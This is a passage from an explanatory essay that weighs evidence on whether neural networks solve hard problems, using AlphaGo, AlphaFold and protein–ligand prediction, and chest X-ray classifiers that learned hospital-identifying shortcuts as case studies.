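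| Effective exploration in Atari games | Agent57 (2020) scored above the human average on all 57 games in the standard set |
| Ability to handle hidden information | Networks reached the top levels of StarCraft II and Generals.io |
| Training data for proving theorems | DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) practised with a program that checks proofs |
| Learning from one example | Language models can pick up many tasks from one or a few examples in their input |

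All five objections are weaker than they were in 2016, but the first four successes all used a simulator or a verifier, so they fit the conditional claim easily. Learning from examples in the input is harder to reconcile with a list of properties drawn from Go.

A commenter called RaelwayScot raised an objection that has held up better, about credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a result. This is easy in Go, because a game soon ends with an undisputed winner and the program can give every move the same credit or blame. People learning from a result can also single out the one decision that mattered, or conclude that they should be more careful in similar situations. Someone replied that judging the value of a position is hardly trivial, and RaelwayScot agreed that calling the problem "non-existent" had been an exaggeration. Companies that now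 train language models on mathematics and programming rely heavily on a checkable final result, so the objection still applies to tasks that never produce one.

Some people also suspected that AlphaGo had only copied humans. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that the 2016 win left this open. AlphaGo might have applied human-level skill more consistently than any human. Gaël Varoquaux similarly notes that a system trained to imitate people can't easily surpass them. AlphaGo Zero answered the objection for Go by succeeding without human games.

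### How far ahead of people the program was

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, written after the second game against Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky (2016) argued that the range of human skill is narrow, so improving programs pass through it quickly. AlphaGo had gone from beating Fan Hui to outclassing Lee in five months. Yudkowsky also said that people who thought they saw mistakes in AlphaGo's play should assume they were wrong, much as an amateur who spots a pattern in share prices should assume it can't make money.

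AlphaGo then lost the fourth game after some plainly bad moves. Yudkowsky added a note to his post saying that the loss at least partly invalidated it. He now suspected that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", and that programs might remain better than people but still beatable for longer than he had thought. He expected stronger programs to settle the question within a few years.

The evidence since then mostly supports the correction. About six years after Yudkowsky wrote, KataGo misjudged rings of stones in a way that a strong human player could exploit without a computer. In a match the game designer Frank Lantz describes, the top professional Shin Jinseo played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, a small advantage worth roughly one extra move. Shin lost the first game and won the next two. Three games are not many, but they suggest the best human is much closer to KataGo than Yudkowsky's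 remark that AI is "either overwhelmingly stupider or overwhelmingly smarter than you" implies.

### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, argued on the eve of the Lee match that people shouldn't infer progress towards general AI from AlphaGo's strength until they had adjusted for the resources behind it. Hardware was the largest adjustment. The weakest version that DeepMind tested, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, had an Elo rating of about 2,200. The largest, with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, was well over 3,000. On the Elo scale, a lead of d points gives an expected win rate of

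1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 800 points means winning 99% of games, so additional hardware alone took the same program from amateur to professional strength.

Brundage thought the one-GPU version was only slightly better than older programs such as Crazy Stone, but its lead of about 270 rating points would mean winning about 83% of games. However, DeepMind gave the programs different thinking times in the two tests. The new method therefore did improve play, but by much less than the headline comparison suggested. Other programs were also improving quickly with neural networks, including one built by one or two people at Facebook that gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months.

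Brundage's other two adjustments were for data and effort. DeepMind had a large collection of human games and a team of 15 to 20 people, including experts in computer Go, while most earlier programs came from much smaller teams. He said he would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing Atari program to Go without changes and got the same result.

These adjustments make AlphaGo look less like a sudden breakthrough in method, but they don't necessarily weaken the case for scale. If 800 Elo points came from hardware, then more hardware clearly helped, and Brundage took this as evidence that the techniques scale well. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* later built a general argument about AI research on this kind of observation. But the evidence all comes from one game. Brundage asked which kinds of thinking do not improve much with huge amounts of computing power,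 data and expert effort, and we can't learn that from a graph of Go ratings.

He also said beforehand that people should consider the methods more general if self-play alone turned out to be enough. AlphaGo Zero showed the following year that it was, so the adjustment for human data no longer applies. The adjustment for hardware is also weaker, since AlphaGo Zero played on four of Google's specialised chips and the version it beat 100–0 had used 48. The adjustment for effort still partly applies, because a large expert team also built the later programs.

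### General methods and general systems

Besides making the argument about built-in structure described above, Gary Marcus objected that the AlphaGo Zero paper claimed success "even in the most challenging of domains" without stating the limits of the result. Go is very challenging for people, but it is a closed world with known rules, and the paper gave no reason to expect the same success elsewhere. Marcus thought that AI would need more innate structure, such as built-in ways of representing objects and causes. Language models have weakened that prediction, since they do well at many tasks without much of this structure. His objection about limits still stands, and KataGo's ring weakness shows that self-play can leave serious gaps even in Go.

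Brundage described the field's progress as finding "general approaches for building narrow systems", which need not bring general systems much closer. AlphaZero, which came later, is an example. Its training procedure was general enough to work for three games, but a network trained on chess can't play Go. A general system would need transfer learning, in which skill at one task helps with another, and Brundage said that transfer learning had not yet had a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo. Researchers have since built language models that can each do many tasks, although by a different route from AlphaGo's.

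The distinction is a better reply to Yudkowsky than to the general claim. Yudkowsky was worried about a system that could do almost everything, and a collection of separate game-players is not such a system. The general claim is only that networks will solve each intractable problem, which could be true even if every problem needed its own network, data and team of experts.

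## Protein structure, the strongest second success

AlphaGo and its successors all practised in a simulator. Protein structure prediction has no fast, exact simulator and no opponent to play against, so DeepMind's success at it in 2020 is a more informative test of the general claim than another board game would be.

### Why the problem looked so hard

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue. The chain usually folds into one compact shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which has a pocket for an iron-containing molecule that lets it store oxygen in muscle. The task is to predict the position of every atom from the sequence of amino acids.

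Laboratories can determine a protein's shape experimentally, often by crystallising the protein and measuring how it scatters X-rays. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, say this work takes months to years for a single protein. By then, laboratories had determined the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions with known sequences.

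In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out how badly a random search for the right shape would do. In a simple version of his argument, each residue can take three arrangements, so a chain of 100 residues has

3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷

possible shapes. A protein that tried 10¹³ of them per second would need about 10²⁷ years to get through them all, yet many real proteins fold within seconds. Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random, and that the forces within the chain guide it towards its final shape. So the count doesn't by itself show that prediction is hard.

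In practice, simulating those forces takes enormous amounts of computing, and nobody could model them accurately enough. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, physics-based methods had some impressive successes with small proteins but did not scale to larger ones.

### The CASP contests

Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). CASP's organisers (2026) collect structures that laboratories are about to solve and release only the sequences. Entrants submit predictions before the experimental results are public, so they can't tune their programs to the answers. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the results.

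The main score is GDT-TS. A program lays the predicted shape over the true one and calculates

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of residues whose central carbon atom lies within 1 ångström of its true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, a bit less than the width of a carbon atom. If 40% of residues are within 1 Å, 65% within 2 Å, 85% within 4 Å and 95% within 8 Å, the score is 71. Very roughly, 20 means a random shape and 50 means that the overall fold is about right. Researchers informally treat 90 as comparable to an experiment.

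Progress was slow for two decades, and *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes the difficult proteins as still "intractable" in 2016. DeepMind first entered in 2018, at CASP13. *Before and after AlphaFold2* reports that on proteins with no known structural relatives, the first AlphaFold had a summed z-score of 52.8, against 36.6 for the runner-up. A z-score is the number of standard deviations an entry lies above the average entry, so these figures show AlphaFold's lead over its rivals but not how accurate its predictions were.

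GDT-TS does show that. *Exploiting Structural Modelling Tools to Explore Host-Translocated Effector Proteins* gives a best score of 65.7 at CASP13 and an average of 85.1 for AlphaFold 2 at CASP14 in 2020. The proteins differed between the two rounds, so the comparison is rough. Within CASP14, where everyone had the same proteins, AlphaFold 2's median error along the backbone of the chain was 0.96 Å, and the next best method's was 2.8 Å. (This measure leaves out the worst-placed 5% of residues.)

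### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins in other organisms. It lines up their sequences in a table called an alignment, with one row per protein and one column per position. The table contains indirect evidence about shape. When two residues touch, a mutation in one can spoil the fit, and a matching mutation in the other can restore it. *Starting at Go* explains that residues in contact therefore vary together over evolutionary time, even if they are far apart along the chain.

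Suppose half of the related proteins have a positively charged residue at position 12, and half have a negatively charged one at position 80. If the two positions varied independently, 25% of the proteins would have both charges. Finding both in 45% would suggest that the positions touch, but it wouldn't be conclusive, since they might vary together only because both touch position 40.

The network has to process many thousands of such clues at once. It keeps two arrays of numbers, one for the alignment and one with an entry for every pair of residues, and passes them through 48 blocks of layers that Jumper and colleagues named the Evoformer. Much of each block's computation uses attention, in which every entry takes a weighted average of other entries, with weights computed from their contents. This lets distant parts of the chain affect each other directly. Each block also updates the entry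 for each pair of residues by multiplying the numbers for those two positions in the alignment and adding up the products over all the related proteins.

The pair entries must also fit together, because they describe one object in space. For any three residues i, j and k, the distances satisfy

d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j)

If residues 12 and 40 are 5 Å apart, and so are 40 and 80, then 12 and 80 can't be 30 Å apart. DeepMind therefore designed the network to update each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that contains it. The network can still violate the triangle inequality, but this design makes the inequality easier to learn.

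Another part of the network, the structure module, turns these arrays into a shape. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece with its own position and orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and repeated rounds of attention move and rotate them into place. The chain may break during this process, which lets the network adjust one region without moving the rest of the protein. The network feeds its output back in as input several times to refine it. At the end, a conventional physics program corrects the bonds, but this doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

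The main loss function compares the predicted shape with the experimental one from the viewpoint of every residue. For each residue k, the training program lines up the predicted and true versions of that residue and measures how far each atom i is from its true position, d_ik. The loss is, in outline,

average over all k and i of min(d_ik, d_max)

The cap d_max stops a few badly misplaced regions from dominating the total. Lining up the residues also lets the loss distinguish a shape from its mirror image, which distances between atoms alone could not do.

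DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where laboratories deposit the structures they solve. That alone gave high accuracy. To improve it further, DeepMind had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on these and the real structures. This resembles self-play, but the rules of Go determine who won a practice game, whereas the predicted structures were guesses. They helped only because the network could already make good ones.

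AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own accuracy at each residue on a scale from 0 to 100. On 10,795 protein chains from after the training period, the estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the network's actual accuracy.

### What the success depended on

AlphaFold 2 drew on about half a century of other people's experiments, collected in the Protein Data Bank since 1971. It also needed databases of protein sequences. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* describes how the computational biologist Martin Steinegger suggested adding a huge collection of sequences from metagenomics, the sequencing of DNA from whole communities of microbes. These sequences made the alignments richer even though they came without structures.

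*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how much such records matter by having general-purpose coding agents, language models that write and run their own programs, predict protein structures within a time limit. The agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, but their accuracy dropped sharply without it. These agents are very different from AlphaFold 2, so the result only suggests that accurate prediction depends heavily on the databases whatever the method.

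DeepMind also had a fixed target and an agreed measure. Most of the proteins in the contest have one stable shape that an experiment can determine, and CASP had spent a quarter of a century working out how to score predictions. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, says in Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the company picked a problem where it could show success or failure "in a clean way". A clear objective later became one of Hassabis's criteria for choosing problems. Protein structure is therefore a good example of the selection bias described earlier.

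The built-in geometry seems to have mattered less later on. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and possible drugs. It is a diffusion model, which starts from randomly placed atoms and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, note that this design removed the special treatment of amino acids and bonds and relied less on evolutionary records. A later system could do without some of what the first one needed, as with human games in Go, but AlphaFold 3 trained on nearly all the available structural data.

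### Natural proteins and the abstract problem

Computer scientists have studied an abstract version of folding, in which a program must find the lowest-energy shape of any chain it is given. This problem is intractable in the complexity-theory sense, even in very simplified models. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that an efficient algorithm for folding every chain made of two kinds of bead on a cubic grid would also give an efficient algorithm for the travelling salesman problem.

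AlphaFold 2 doesn't conflict with that proof. Natural selection has favoured sequences that fold quickly and reliably, whereas a random sequence would usually have no single stable shape. The Protein Data Bank is more selective still, because a protein has to hold a shape long enough for someone to measure it. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes that such proteins settle into without reproducing how they fold, and its predictions aren't guaranteed to be accurate for chains that evolution never produced.

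Within that range it does much more than copy known structures. Jumper and colleagues report high accuracy on new folds, and the network correctly predicted a protein of 2,180 residues that had no structural relatives in the archive. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) criticise AlphaFold's successors but also accept that AlphaFold 2 generalised to difficult proteins without similar known structures, which they credit to the information in billions of related sequences.

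### Several shapes, few relatives and RNA

Accuracy falls when there is little evolutionary evidence. Škrinjar and colleagues mention "orphan" proteins, which have few or no known relatives. A similar problem affects antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to bind to a virus or other target. An antibody and its target have no long shared history of matching mutations, and *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* reports that AlphaFold 2 was less accurate on such pairs. CASP's organisers still call immune complexes "a major failure area" for deep learning.

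Other proteins switch between shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes. Masters and colleagues cite research indicating that when AlphaFold correctly predicts the alternative shape of a fold-switching protein, it does so from memorised structures. Moult called structure prediction "largely solved" in 2020, but Randolph points out that this applied to one benchmark.

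RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, also folds into complicated shapes. Predicting these shapes is similar enough to predicting protein structure to be a fair test of whether the success with proteins carries over. CASP's organisers report that at CASP16 in 2024, and in a public competition that followed, deep-learning methods for RNA and DNA were usually no better than older ones, and that both kinds failed badly when no related structure was available. They add that new methods are appearing quickly, so the result may not last.

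### Binding to drug molecules

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, or ligand, fits into a protein. AlphaFold 3 looked excellent at predicting this. On PoseBusters, a standard set of test cases, it placed about 81% of ligands within 2 Å of their true position without being given the binding site. The previous best program placed 38% that accurately.

Škrinjar and colleagues suspected that many test cases were too similar to the training data. They collected 2,600 protein–ligand structures that laboratories had released after September 2021, the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. For each one they found the most similar training example and scored the similarity from 0 to 100:

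similarity = share of the binding pocket in common × overlap of the two ligands in shape and chemistry

If a pocket is 80% the same and its ligand has 50% overlap, the score is 40. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand was within 2 Å of its true position and its distances to the surrounding protein atoms were accurate.

All four programs did much better on cases that resembled their training data. Some harmless explanations are possible, and the study tested several of them:

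- The unfamiliar cases might have been harder physically. But a conventional docking program, which fits a ligand into a pocket by estimating the forces between them, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases when given the true pocket.
- The programs might have had the wrong protein shape. But AlphaFold 3 modelled the surroundings of the ligand well in 92% of cases.
- The programs might have found the right answer and ranked it too low. That did happen, but success still depended on similarity when the researchers picked the best of 25 predictions for each case.

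On the familiar cases, copying the ligand's position from the most similar training example came close to matching AlphaFold 3. In PoseBusters, 87% of the cases had a similarity above 50, which explains much of the high scores there. The test structures were released after the training data, but many still resembled it because laboratories keep solving variations on the same proteins and drugs.

Masters and colleagues altered the proteins. In the enzyme CDK2, they replaced all 11 residues that hold the molecule ATP in place. One version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything ATP could bind to. Another used phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket. A third gave every residue roughly the opposite properties. With glycine, all four programs tested still put ATP in the same place. With phenylalanine, two of them left it entirely inside the blocked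 pocket, and some predictions contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

The programs had been trained on that CDK2 structure, so the team repeated the tests on a structure of another enzyme, MEK1, that was not in their training data. Three of the four programs kept the ligand close to its original position each time. The team then altered 285 complexes and ran them through AlphaFold 3. Among predictions with confidence above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed 78% of ligands correctly in the original proteins, and between 42% and 52% stayed in the same place after the binding site was disrupted, depending on the kind of change.

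Some of these results are weaker evidence against the programs than they seem, because the programs always have to put the ligand somewhere, and an emptied pocket may still be the most likely place. The expected answers also came from chemical reasoning, not from measurements on the altered proteins. The phenylalanine test is stronger evidence, since the pocket no longer has room for the ligand. The programs do respond to some physical changes, however. When the researchers made a sugar ligand bulkier one step at a time, Chai-1 moved it out of the pocket immediately and AlphaFold 3 did so gradually.

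The predictions can still be useful despite poor scores on unfamiliar ligands. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites earlier trials in which researchers searched for new ligands using either AlphaFold 2's predicted proteins or experimental structures. The two approaches found similar numbers of ligands, of similar quality. A separate docking program placed the ligands, so AlphaFold 2 only had to predict the protein structures, which it does well.

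### More data and newer models

The evidence is mixed on whether the programs simply need more examples of ligands. Škrinjar and colleagues found somewhat better results for kinds of ligand that occur more than 100 times in the training data, even in unfamiliar surroundings. But they also tested Boltz-2, which was trained on over 25,000 more entries from the Protein Data Bank than Boltz-1. With the extra data, more test cases resembled something in training, but the program seemed no better on those that didn't.

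Drug companies have many unpublished structures. IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, relaying a report in *Nature*, says that a group of companies trained OpenFold3, an open-source counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on more than 20,000 private structures, and that the resulting model clearly outperformed models trained on public data. Boltz-2 added more structures than this, so the private structures' relevance to drugs probably matters more than their number.

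Other companies also claim large gains. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, announced a system called IsoDDE. Endpoints News reported that the company says IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's success rate at predicting how proteins bind to drugs and how antibodies bind to their targets. Isomorphic has disclosed little about how the system works, according to Clinical Laboratory International. In November, DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ* reported that Geodesic Intelligence's NovaAtom-Lite had a 79% success rate on antibody tests, against 47% for AlphaFold 3. These are the companies' own figures, and a test like Škrinjar's would show whether the gains extend to unfamiliar molecules.

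The independent contests show less dramatic progress. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* describes predicting the basic fold of a single compact protein as "nearly solved", and reports that no folds were missed at CASP16. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, agree, but they found that complicated assemblies, antibodies and the effects of mutations were still difficult to predict. CASP's organisers saw signs of a plateau.

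The results of CASP17 came out at the end of November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes several first places for a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, including in single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their answers. The report relies on the team's own account, and a first place doesn't show how much accuracy on immune complexes has risen since 2024.

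### What proteins add to the evidence from Go

Before 2020, someone could reasonably have held a strict version of the conditional claim, that networks solve hard problems only if a simulator can supply unlimited practice. In a looser version, a large body of relevant data could take the simulator's place. Unlike the Go result, the protein result can distinguish between the two versions. The table continues the made-up example from the first section and splits the conditional claim's probability equally between them.

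| Hypothesis | Probability after Go | Probability of success on proteins | Product | Probability after proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General claim | 0.155 | 0.9 | 0.140 | 0.26 |
| Conditional claim, simulator required | 0.388 | 0.2 | 0.078 | 0.15 |
| Conditional claim, rich data also enough | 0.388 | 0.8 | 0.310 | 0.58 |
| Networks cannot do this kind of problem | 0.069 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
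| Sum | 1.000 | | 0.535 | 1.00 |

The success with protein structure improves the odds of the general claim against the two versions of the conditional claim combined from 1:5 to about 1:2.8. This supports the general claim, whereas Go alone did not. The looser conditional claim gains more probability in absolute terms, and it also predicts the difficulties with orphan proteins, RNA and unfamiliar ligands, for which relevant data are scarce.

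However, the looser claim is harder to test. Anyone can check whether a problem has a simulator, but knowing beforehand how much data is enough, or which data are relevant, is much harder. The Protein Data Bank contains many thousands of structures with ligands, so a forecaster in 2020 might well have called drug binding a data-rich problem too.

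## Chest X-rays, where test scores did not carry over between hospitals

Hospitals keep huge archives of X-rays with written reports by radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, so reading X-rays also looked like a problem with plenty of data. In November 2016, eight months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though according to Data Skeptic, he added "it might be ten years".

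The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling. Networks had recently become very good at recognising what was in a photograph, and an X-ray is also an image with a right answer. Gans distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images and his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice also depended on how hospitals work, which was outside Hinton's field. Later that month, Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital told a radiology congress that AI would add to radiologists' abilities without making them obsolete, according to RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016).

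### How a classifier learns and how researchers score it

An X-ray classifier takes the brightness of each pixel and produces a probability, p, that the image shows a disease such as pneumonia. The usual loss function is

loss = −log p, if the image's label is "pneumonia"

loss = −log(1 − p), if the label is "no pneumonia"

For an image with pneumonia, the loss is about 0.11 if the network outputs 0.9 and about 2.3 if it outputs 0.1. Doctors can't re-examine 100,000 images to label them, so researchers usually use software to extract the labels from the written reports. They keep some patients' images out of training and test the network on those.

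Simply counting right answers would be misleading. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a program that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore look at every possible threshold above which the program could raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more of the sick patients but also flags more of the healthy ones. The ROC curve plots the share of sick patients flagged against the share of healthy patients flagged, and the area under it (AUC) equals

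AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ × P(s₊ = s₋)

where s₊ is the program's score for a randomly chosen image with the disease and s₋ its score for a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

CheXNet, a neural network from 2017, seemed to prove Hinton right. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, it was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

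### The same network at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues reproduced CheXNet and tested it on X-rays from hospitals it had not trained on. They had 112,120 images from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing.

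| Trained on | AUC on new images from the training hospitals | AUC at the other training site | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

The versions trained at a single hospital did clearly worse at the other one. They also scored a little lower in Indiana, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, too few to rule out chance. The version trained on both hospitals had by far the best test score, but its score dropped in Indiana by more than chance could plausibly explain.

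Its score of 0.931 is odd, because the network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, about the same as the versions trained on a single hospital's images. Training on both hospitals' images hardly improved its ability to tell sick from healthy patients within either hospital. Nearly all the gain came from comparing images from one hospital with images from the other.

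### Scoring well by recognising the hospital

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff used for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The labels also differed because the software for Mount Sinai counted a case as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

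A program could ignore the lungs and give every Mount Sinai image a score of 0.342 and every NIH image 0.012. At those rates, the test set would contain roughly these numbers of images.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 2,872 | 5,516 |
| NIH | 266 | 21,796 |

About 91.5% of the pneumonia images are from Mount Sinai, and about 79.8% of the others are from NIH. The program ranks a pair correctly when the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, and it ties when both are from the same hospital. So

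AUC ≈ 0.915 × 0.798 + ½ × (0.915 × 0.202 + 0.085 × 0.798) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for this rule on the real test images, which is better than either single-hospital network achieved on its own hospital's patients. But the rule gives every patient at a hospital the same score, so it is useless to a doctor at either hospital.

A network can easily learn to follow such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the tokens wouldn't have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough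 to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Being able to recognise the hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia network relied on that information, so the researchers ran an experiment. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

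| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis, the networks' test score rose and their score in Indiana fell. This is strong evidence that they used the clue. Training had worked as designed, since using this clue lowers the average loss on images from those two places.

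Building a separate network for each hospital wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell images taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detection

Researchers call this *shortcut learning*, in which a network learns a clue that goes along with the right answer in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease from chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so a network could get every answer right just by recognising the source.

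DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks the same way, combining 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, with the NIH collection as negatives. The networks did well on new images from those sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Simpler networks also did worse on the Spanish images.

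The team then edited individual X-rays. Pasting in a left–right marker in the style common among the COVID-19 images raised the network's estimate that the patient had the disease by more than swapping random patches did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture also raised the estimate. Cloudiness in the lungs, a real sign of the disease, affected the networks' answers too, but DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of the performance to such signs. They also warn that testing at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. For example, a network can predict a patient's sex from an X-ray at almost any hospital, and if more men than women have the disease at both the original hospital and the new one, relying on sex will improve the network's scores at both.

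### What current systems can do

The networks in these studies each answered a few fixed questions. Newer multimodal models, language models that also accept images, can respond to almost any question about a scan. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on 50 deliberately difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with one unambiguous diagnosis. Qualified radiologists scored 83% and trainees 45%. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. Three months later, the team's follow-up, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), reported that Google's next model scored 51%.

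Scores on fifty cases chosen for their difficulty are weak evidence about routine work, and companies have released stronger models since. Mercor, a company that runs AI evaluations, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the public version of a broader set of medical questions with images and 64.7% on Mercor's own extension. Claude Opus 5's score dropped by about as much. The extension may be harder, or the models may have seen some of the public questions in training.

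Models still seem to be weak at interpreting the image itself. In *ABRA* (2026), models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro used software tools to do radiology tasks. They operated the tools well, but scored close to zero at marking abnormalities on scans when they weren't given the correct findings. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) points to a modern kind of shortcut, in which a model can answer some questions about an X-ray without relying on the X-ray.

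More specialised systems do better on common tasks. Álvaro Palazón, a Spanish radiologist interviewed in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, says AI reads emergency-department chest and bone images about as well as an ordinary radiologist but not as well as a specialist. Knowable Magazine says AI matches or exceeds human performance. Other work aims for wider coverage. Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) reports that *Science* has published a general medical-imaging model from Alibaba.

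Breast screening provides some of the most encouraging evidence. Smithsonian Magazine describes a Swedish trial, published in 2026, in which women who had AI-assisted screening had fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings. Some cancers diagnosed at that stage are ones the previous screening missed, so this result concerns patients' health and can't come from a favorable choice of test images. The magazine adds that the technology could reduce doctors' workloads.

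An earlier generation of breast-screening software had also looked good in controlled studies. Mousa describes a study that followed 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven that began using the software, doctors performed 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. In another experiment, specialists who used such software caught about half of the cancers, while those reading the same films without it caught 68%. Many of those using the software seemed to take the absence of a warning as a sign that the film was clean. A good result from a trial with real patients is therefore much stronger evidence than a high AUC.

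### Why there are still radiologists

Radiologists are in greater demand than when Hinton spoke. According to Mousa, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and average pay was over 48% higher than in 2015. Knowable Magazine reports that the number of radiologists is growing steadily.

According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that his prediction had covered only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In Big Technology's June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he said he had been "way early". His idea of the job came from a former student who didn't much like people and spent all his time interpreting scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

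Most radiologists do a lot besides reading scans. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in 2012 in which interpreting images took only 36% of their time, with the rest going to supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the interpreting and the other work per case stayed the same, each case would take 64% as much time. The number of cases would then have to grow by

1/0.64 − 1 ≈ 56%

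to keep the same number of radiologists busy. That is quite possible, since Fortune (2026) reports that caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and cheaper scans tend to mean more scans. However, a reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read. For someone who spends 90% of their time reading, the number of cases would have to grow tenfold.

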